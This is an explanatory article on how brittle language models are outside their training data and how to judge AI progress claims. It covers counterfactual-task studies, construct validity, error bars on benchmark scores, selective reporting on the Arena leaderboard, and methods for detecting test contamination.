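# Brittleness of language models outside their training data, and how to judge whether an AI advance is real

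## What brittleness means and why a test score does not reveal it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It is brittle if its performance drops sharply when a problem changes in a way that leaves the required skill and the difficulty the same. For example, a brittle model might correctly work out how many rolls a baker has left but go wrong when the same problem is about a florist. If it goes wrong because the second problem is harder, that is ordinary failure.

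Most claims about progress in AI rest on benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a marking rule, that researchers use to compare models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. It does not show how the model got them right, so a rising score may reflect a new ability, closer familiarity with the test, or both. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures.

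### How training works

Developers train a language model mostly in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It receives a passage, often from the internet, and at each position it assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that this teaches more than fluent prose. The internet contains many sums followed by their answers, so a model that gets better at predicting such text also learns some arithmetic.

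The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts. This works best with *verifiable tasks*, whose answers a program can check reliably, such as sums, code that has to pass tests, and formal proofs. OpenAI used this method to train its September 2024 model, o1. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how o1 breaks a problem into steps in a "chain of thought" before it answers. A language model trained to work through intermediate steps like this is called a *reasoning model*.

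A model's *training distribution* is the range of material and tasks that its developers trained it on, along with how often each kind appears. The frequencies matter as well as the range. For example, one simple cipher shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another shifts every letter 12 places. The same procedure decodes both, but by McCoy and colleagues' count, the 13-place version is over 100 times more common in internet text.

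### Five ways to leave the training distribution

A problem is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the training material in some stated way. The definition has to specify the way because a problem can be familiar in some ways and unfamiliar in others. In one simple problem, a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls, and the solver must find how many remain. The answer is 4 × 6 − 9 = 15.

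| What changes | The altered problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | Nine rolls have gone to customers. The baker had filled four trays, with six rolls to a tray. What remains? | 15 |
| Values | A baker fills 7 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls remain? | 37 |
| Length | The baker keeps unsold rolls for the next day, and bakes and sells different numbers every day. The problem lists 30 days. How many rolls remain at the end? | Depends on the list; 89 operations instead of 2 |
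| Combination of known steps | The baker gives away the 15 remaining rolls, one a day, starting on a Tuesday. On which weekday does the last roll go? | Tuesday |
| Kind of task | The bakery's ledger uses invented symbols. Here are three old pages and the stock on each date. Work out the notation and write today's page. | Depends on the notation |

The first two rows are the cleanest tests of brittleness because the skill stays the same and the difficulty stays roughly the same. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a real case of the first kind. One frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) counted a row of identical letters correctly up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did, even though counting doesn't depend on the separator.

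A drop in accuracy on longer problems is harder to interpret. Suppose a model gets each operation right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the original problem 98% of the time and the thirty-day version about 41% of the time, because 0.99 to the 89th power is about 0.41. Small errors adding up explain this large drop without reference to the training data.

There is no agreed measure of difficulty for new combinations or new kinds of task, so testers look for a similar, familiar task to compare with. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), for instance, sets programming tasks in deliberately odd languages and compares the results with those in mainstream languages. It falls somewhere between the last two rows because it combines familiar program logic with strange notation.

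### Why a right answer settles little

Suppose a model answers 15 to the original problem. It may have worked out what to multiply and subtract, reproduced an answer from its training data, or followed the rule of thumb "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third". The mark is the same in all three cases. A *perturbation test*, which alters benchmark questions in a controlled way and compares scores before and after, can separate these cases, but only if it makes the right alteration. The rule of thumb still gives the right answer when the values change (7 × 8 − 19 is 37), so a tester who changed only the values would miss it. The rule fails in the first row of the table, where the numbers come in a different order and it gives 9 × 4 − 6, or 30.

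Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a theoretical account of how such shortcuts arise. They compare a model that can see all of its earlier working with one that solves each subtask in isolation. The two do about equally well on problems like those in training. But the model that sees everything can fit the training data by relying on text irrelevant to the current subtask, and this shortcut fails when that text changes. In their analysis, the correct rule was also available to the model, but training produced the shortcut because it was simpler.

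A model may also answer from memory, because test questions or their answers can leak into its training data. This is called *contamination*. *Soft contamination* is training on items that match a test item in content but not in wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reviews earlier work that found leading commercial models can fill in hidden answer options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, far more often than chance would allow.

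Outsiders can seldom solve this by looking at the training data, because companies rarely publish it. Even an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually comes without it. When a training set is published, it is too large to read. Hao Peng, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, says in MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) that as models grow, understanding their training data gets harder "even for open models".

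A variation that is out of distribution one year may be routine training material the next. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that when a model fails on altered questions, a common remedy is to produce many altered questions and train on those. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had disclosed nothing about the training. Marcus wrote that the result could be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of machine-generated data and automatic checking with no wider reach, and that readers could not tell which.

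This vagueness is also a problem for critics of language models. A contributor to *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that if "inside the training distribution" covers every abstract recombination of everything people have written, it is unclear what would fall outside. Anyone can declare a failure out of distribution after seeing it. The objection seems right, and is a good reason to name the kind of shift before running the test.

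Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the benchmark is saturated or the harness changes. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. The *harness* is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and how it manages its context (the text the model can see at once). A model may pass a test with a calculator and fail it without one, so the harness has to stay fixed while the questions change.

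### The counterfactual tasks of 2023 and 2024

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did much to shape the modern form of the dispute. The researchers took 11 tasks that models did well and created "counterfactual" versions, changing a rule in each but keeping the procedure. In one, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so that 27 + 15 makes 43. Others asked for guitar chords on a retuned guitar, or for the legality of chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The idea is that someone can follow the changed rule if they know how to add, but not if they have only memorised sums.

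GPT-4 got 100% of the additions right in base 10, 82.3% in base 8, and 23.4% in base 9. To check that it understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked which number follows a given one in base 9, and GPT-4 answered 90% of those correctly. Base 8 is more common in computing than base 9, so performance seemed to depend on how common the base was, not just on whether it was the default.

In the same study, GPT-4's base-9 score rose to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10, when it reasoned step by step and first saw 16 worked examples. A model with no transferable skill could hardly have come that close to its base-10 score. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also acknowledged that the two versions were only approximately equal in difficulty, because base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average.

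McCoy and colleagues argued that because language models are trained to predict text, the probability of a piece of text should affect their accuracy even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They had GPT-4 decode a shift cipher, which is a mechanical task. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. They used plain prompts without step-by-step working. They claimed that unlikely cases are harder for these models than likely ones, but did not argue that the models were incapable of handling them.

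After reasoning models arrived, the same group repeated the tests with o1, and much of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the rare variant that uses second letters. But when McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder by having every word begin with the same letter, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The easier version had hidden this difference because o1's scores on it were already near the maximum. On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

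Later results also show clear improvement, but some brittleness remains. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) includes a test of two small models, both trained with reinforcement learning, on problems whose rules contradict common knowledge. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, though both models are far from the frontier. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models were clearly better than their predecessors, but their performance still fluctuated strongly between versions of a simple problem with the same structure and difficulty.

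The survey by Song and colleagues is the best single overview of known failures. It separates failures that stem from how the models are built, failures specific to a field of application, and unstable performance under minor variations. The last of these is closest to brittleness as defined here. The survey lists models that learn "A is B" but cannot supply "B is A", models that can state two facts but fail to combine them, and models that miscount. Most of the models it names were released between GPT-4 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, so it is more useful for deciding what kinds of failure to look for than for predicting what a model of late 2026 will get wrong.

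Current models are very uneven. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine, while three people averaged 96.1%. This result shows a missing ability more than brittleness, because the test has no familiar version on which the models do well. A few months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers admitted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had no good answer to the title's question.

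### Three positions and what they predict

The *pattern-matching view* holds that models reproduce patterns from their training data and fail beyond them. Marcus has argued for it since 1998. In the original demonstration, Marcus trained a small neural network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers in binary notation, and then tested it on odd ones. In an interview in CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, Marcus recalled that the network handled some new even numbers but systematically failed on the odd ones. Even numbers in binary all end in 0, so the network had never had to produce a final 1. In June 2025, Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* applied the argument to reasoning models, after researchers at Apple had reported that these models broke down on longer versions of classic puzzles.

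In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and credited Alpöge's guidance, the proof-checking language Lean and a huge library of formal mathematics, which most fields lack. This claim is narrower than the 2025 one. On this view, models can succeed spectacularly where a program can check the answer, but that success will carry over poorly to medicine or business, and small alterations will continue to cause errors in new models, including the best ones.

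The *coverage view* holds that models generalise, but only where training material is dense. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, come closest to holding this view. They asked models for the best move in 500 positions that are very common in master games, 500 that they reached by random legal moves from the start, and 500 with pieces placed at random. The same rules determine which moves are legal in all three sets, yet Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of the positions respectively, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%.

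Those figures come from the lowest reasoning settings. The researchers also counted wrongly formatted moves as illegal, which accounts for nearly half of Claude's total, although the pattern held when they read the moves in a second notation. More reasoning improved GPT-5's play on every kind of board. The proportional improvement was largest on positions reached by random play and smallest on scattered ones, so the ratio of its losses on scattered boards to those on familiar boards grew from about 16 to about 25. Pleiss and colleagues take the wider ratio as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, though one could equally stress that the errors shrank everywhere. They also acknowledge that scattered positions may simply be harder to play well, and that they could only estimate what was in the training data. If the coverage view is right, performance should decline gradually as problems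 get less familiar, and training on one kind of task should improve performance on that kind while leaving distant kinds about as weak as before.

The *test-flaw view* holds that most reported failures either come from flaws in the tests or fade as models improve. In May 2025, Webb, Holyoak and Lu made a careful case for the first claim in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Critics had shown that GPT-4 did badly at letter analogies (if a b c becomes a b d, what does i j k become?) once they shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues suspected that the problem was counting, because finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet means locating a letter's position in a list, which GPT-4 did poorly. When they let it write and run code, which it used only to look up positions, it performed roughly as well as humans. When they told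 it not to run code, it scored 22.5%, about the same as the ordinary GPT-4. They limited their conclusion to analogies and left open whether models rely on retrieval in other kinds of reasoning. Lawsen raised a similar objection to the Apple puzzle study in 2025, arguing that its design may have unfairly lowered the scores.

The mathematical results of 2026 increased support for the second half, that failures fade. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocked "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about dangers from AI, argued that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything one can definitely test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If the test-flaw view is right, a gap will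 mostly close once testers give the model suitable tools, enough room to answer and questions of matched difficulty, and whatever remains will shrink with each generation of models, including on tasks that nobody trained them for.

The test-flaw and coverage views differ on that last clause. If a gap closes when a new model comes out, Webb's side can say that the failure faded, while Pleiss's side can say that the developers added practice material. The improved score fits both explanations, so deciding between them requires either a task that no developer can have prepared for or a model whose whole training set is known.

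## Establishing what was measured and whether the difference exceeds chance

Nobody can check a headline like "Model X reasons at expert level", because it leaves out almost everything a tester would need to repeat the test. Adding seven details makes the claim specific enough to be proved wrong. The example in the last column is invented.

| Detail | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Companies release several versions under one name | X, September release, highest reasoning setting |
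| Tasks | "Reasoning" could mean school sums or research problems | 500 graduate-level physics questions |
| Harness | Tools and memory can change a score a lot | No tools, one standard prompt |
| Attempts | More tries give more chances to succeed | One per question |
| Computing budget | Longer reasoning often raises the score | At most 50,000 tokens per question |
| Human comparison | "Expert" could mean a specialist or a student in a hurry | Twenty doctoral students, 30 minutes per question |
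| Examiner | Some examiners gain from a high score | X's developer |

The claim now reads: "On 500 graduate-level physics questions, the September release of X got 81% right with one try each and no tools, while twenty doctoral students averaged 74%. X's developer ran the test." It no longer includes the words "reasons" and "expert". If an announcement omits one of these details, it's best to treat that detail as unknown.

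Readers can easily overlook which version of a model was tested. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, differed from the one people could download. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the downloadable version.

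### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Designers often name a benchmark after a general ability, such as "reading comprehension". In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic", because it describes what the designers hope the test measures. A test has construct validity if it actually measures the ability it is meant to measure.

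In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers deal with that question. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The review ends with eight recommendations.

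| Recommendation | What the reviewers found or advised |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78% of papers gave a definition, but about half of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only that ability | 21% required a particular output format, which can itself cause errors |
| Choose representative tasks | 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get |
| Admit the limits of reused material | 38% reused earlier benchmarks or human exams |
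| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions back, and check whether models may have seen the sources |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from the ability or from something else |
| Justify the test's validity | 53% offered some evidence |

Only 32% of the papers compared models with people, so claims of "expert level" performance often lack a human baseline, even when the test is sound. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

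These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024, so newer tests may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how reused material can mislead. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how it will do with awkward numbers. They discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, at greater length. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. But its designers also present it as a probe of "informal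 reasoning", and solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a higher score may reflect improvement in any of the three.

Comparing scores across tests is one way to separate such abilities. If a benchmark measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests (*convergent validity*), and its scores should correlate much less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (*discriminant validity*). About 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others meant to measure similar abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks.

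Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability, because a finite set of particular tasks can't stand for "language understanding" as a whole. Their title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They still think benchmarks are useful for narrower claims.

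### Why flawed benchmarks have still driven progress

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of these criticisms and still defends benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. The article also describes their influence, including how a neural network set off the deep learning boom in 2012 by easily beating its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification test.

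In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test questions hidden. Instead, they put them online and competed on the same ones for years, which should have produced models that were good at the test and little else. But when researchers later tried the models on other image collections, the ranking largely held. It held even when they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset that matched ImageNet only in size. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

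If that is right, "X beats Y" is a safer claim than "X is 81% accurate". But Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less reliable than rankings of ImageNet models. The ImageNet models all trained on the same images, while language models train on different and mostly undisclosed text, so a worse model may win because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material just before the test. This would make the comparison fairer, but outsiders can't easily do it with models whose parameters are secret.

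When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose the ranking uses average position, and model A beats model B on two tasks but loses to it on a third. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now suppose two weak models join, finishing below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on the third task and its average becomes 2, so B leads with 1.67, although neither A nor B has changed.

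### How large a difference can chance produce?

Even on a good test, a score depends partly on luck, because the designers could have asked other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains to researchers how to measure this uncertainty. If a model would get a proportion *p* of all such questions right, its score on *n* of them typically misses *p* by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

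The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary by chance if the model were tested on different samples of similar questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side of the score will contain the true value about 95% of the time, so the model's real ability could plausibly be anywhere from 76.4% to 83.6%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For the same 80% score, the standard error is 7.3 points on a 30-question exam and 0.3 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

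Suppose a new model scores 81% on a 500-question test and the old one scored 75%. The standard errors of these scores are 1.8 and 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.6 points. The six-point rise is 2.3 times that. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. So the rise is probably real, but its true size could be from about 1 point to 11. On a 100-question test, chance would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time.

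That calculation assumes the two scores came from separate sets of questions. If both models answered the same 500, a stronger test counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better. Suppose the new model got 50 questions right that the old one missed, and missed 20 that the old one got right. The net gain is 30 questions, the same six points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 70 tosses would split 50–20 or more unevenly only about once in 2,000 tries.

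The paired test is stronger because some questions are hard for both models. If their successes were unrelated, models scoring 75% and 81% would disagree on about 170 questions, and pairing wouldn't help. Here they disagree on only 70, so the difference between their scores is less noisy. A reader needs both models' results on each question to run this test, and an announcement with only two percentages doesn't provide them.

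The standard error measures only the chance variation from the choice of questions. It does not account for leaked questions or wrong answer keys. It is also too small when questions come in groups, such as ten about the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage may fail all ten.

### One success in five tries, or five out of five

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. Testers can count a problem as solved if any of *k* tries succeeds, or only if all of them do. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the two success rates are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. With five tries and a 50% chance of success on each, the rates are about 97% and 3%.

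Someone who can easily and reliably recognise a right answer needs the any-try figure, the chance that at least one of several tries is right. A mathematician with a proof checker, for example, can discard four failed proofs and keep the fifth. The all-tries figure, the chance that every try is right, matters more to a company that lets a model issue refunds unchecked, because customers will make the same kind of request repeatedly. A model that is right 90% of the time gets five in a row right only 59% of the time. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer needs the single-try rate.

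A model that averages 50% might have an even chance on every problem, or it might always solve the same half and never the other. In the second case, the share of problems solved at least once and the share solved every time are both 50%, and extra attempts are a waste of money. Only repeated runs on the same problems can distinguish the two cases. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which the highest scores came from answers the model rarely gave, so the model could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any given try.

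### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also run many tests and publish only the best result. Suppose the developer compares two equally good models on 20 unrelated benchmarks and counts a difference as real if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Readers who are shown only the benchmark that produced a false alarm can't know about the other 19.

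The best-documented dispute over this concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and they vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one language model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, excluding ties, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

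Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site under code names and could then publish only their preferred variant's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Each rating is the variant's true quality plus random error, and the highest rating tends to belong to a variant whose error was positive. The winner's rating is therefore too high on average, even if all the variants are identical.

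To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

The size of the bias is in dispute. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped.

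The overlap is real, but it doesn't answer the objection. The copies' scores differ by chance, so publishing the higher one tends to overstate the model's score. The copies' margins of error of about 21 points imply a standard error of roughly 11. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score, on average, about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. With more votes per copy, this bias would shrink towards Arena's figure. The 100-point figure looks far too high as an estimate of luck alone, but a bias of 10 or 20 points could still move a model several places.

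Variants can also differ in quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the site's operators object that the simulation mixes these differences with random error, and argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That is fair if voters want the same things from a model as the reader does. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will tune models to the site. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts, graded by a language model rather than by people.

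Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they disclosed this. Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

Arena has changed its rules since the dispute. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, a score from private testing is preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

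But Arena did not adopt the main recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. The only stated limit on the number of variants is the site's capacity. A reader who sees a new model at the top should therefore check whether its score is still preliminary and whether its lead exceeds the margin of error.

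## Checking whether the model trained on the test

A high score means less if the model was trained on the test questions. Training data can include exact copies of the questions, reworded versions, or a large batch of practice tasks of the same type. All three can raise a score, but the usual checks reliably catch only exact copies.

### How a test gets into training

Verbatim copies of test questions mostly get into training data by accident, because benchmark designers post their questions online and developers collect text from the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found over 16% of MMLU contaminated for Meta's Llama 2. A more recent case is Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026)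 found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and they think the copies are the likely reason. The developers have since fixed the error.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much leaked information can raise a model's test score. Singh invented 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on a secret fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh then fine-tuned two open-weight models, which means training them further on a small, chosen set of examples. One copy of each model got the facts for half of the tasks, and another copy got the facts for the other half. Without the facts, the models scored about 25%, which is chance. The facts added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, and still added 2.8 to 5.6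 points after Singh restructured the data or code in the task. These gains isolate the effect of memory, because the models could not have found the answers by reasoning. The gains vary by model and type of task, so readers cannot simply subtract them from a published score.

Soft contamination is harder to recognise. One task in MBPP, a set of beginners' programming problems, is to write a Python function that reverses only the vowels in a piece of text. Olmo 3's training data contains a Java program that does the same thing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which training on masked or altered test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

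Developers can also produce practice tasks in a benchmark's style without copying any of its questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on data that excluded the test questions, and its average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks rose by 11.3 points. When they added half of the test questions, with worked answers, the average rose by another 8.8 points, so the leak helped less than ordinary practice did. The gain from practice can be real learning, but the score doesn't show how far that learning extends beyond the practised type of task.

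### What each detection method can show

The standard way to check whether a model trained on test questions, which *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes, is to search the training data for any run of 13 words that also appears in a question. A match is good evidence of a copy. But only someone with the training data can run the search, and it misses a copy in which every thirteenth word has been changed.

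Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the methods that developers disclosed for nine model releases. Nearly all of these methods look for literal matches, either runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens, or strings of characters. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details. Some developers of smaller models have gone further. For instance, *IronLLM* (2026) combines a search for shared five-word runs with a search for training instructions close in meaning to a test question.

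**Marker strings.** *BetterBench* (2024) recommends that designers put a unique string of characters in every public test file so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it almost certainly trained on a file that contained it, although this doesn't show that its score changed. If it can't, it may still have trained on copies of the questions that lack the string.

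*AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same marker string in its public files and on its unpublished questions. A model that recites the string has probably seen only the public files. Reciting it is evidence of a leak of the unpublished questions only if the model's developer never had access to the public files, which is hard to establish for anything on the open web. Using a different marker for each set would avoid this problem.

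Outsiders can check by giving a model the beginning of a test question and asking for the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions.

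Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a Qwen model related to Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. The opening words alone don't contain enough information to solve the problem. On a test released later, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a completion rate of zero.

This helped explain why other researchers had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that on MATH-500, the random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

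A failure to complete the question is much weaker evidence. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) notes that closed commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training text verbatim, so a model may fail to complete a question it trained on.

Related methods check whether a model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the words of a test question. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), these signals can be weak in modern models and sensitive to small changes in wording. When Wang and colleagues deliberately trained finished reasoning models on test questions, most of the detectors they tried did little better than guessing.

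**Comparing questions from before and after the cut-off.** A model's training cut-off is the date its developer stopped collecting training text. If a model does much better on problems published before that date than on later ones, a leak is a plausible reason. Wu and colleagues combined this comparison with the completion test. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the question for 20% of the AIME problems from 2024 and none of those from 2025.

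Comparing scores this way is riskier because one year's problems may be harder. The sets are also small. For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between two 30-question sets has a standard error of about 10 points, so even a 15-point drop could be due to chance.

**Writing a fresh test of equal difficulty** takes the most work, but it directly measures how much training on the test changed the score, and it doesn't require access to the training data. The best-known example is GSM1k.

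### GSM1k and what it found

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned new problems to imitate GSM8K, a set of school word problems. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. The team kept 1,205 after discarding those on which a second person reached a different answer, those that failed a general audit, and finally enough others to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

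The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the team checked this. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older language models, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

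Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on them at almost every size. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions in each set, a gap of 8 points is far too large to be chance, but a gap of 2 could be.

Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so its GSM8K score was inflated. But it still got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as a Llama model over 25 times its size.

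Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models showed no drop. Their developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaks.

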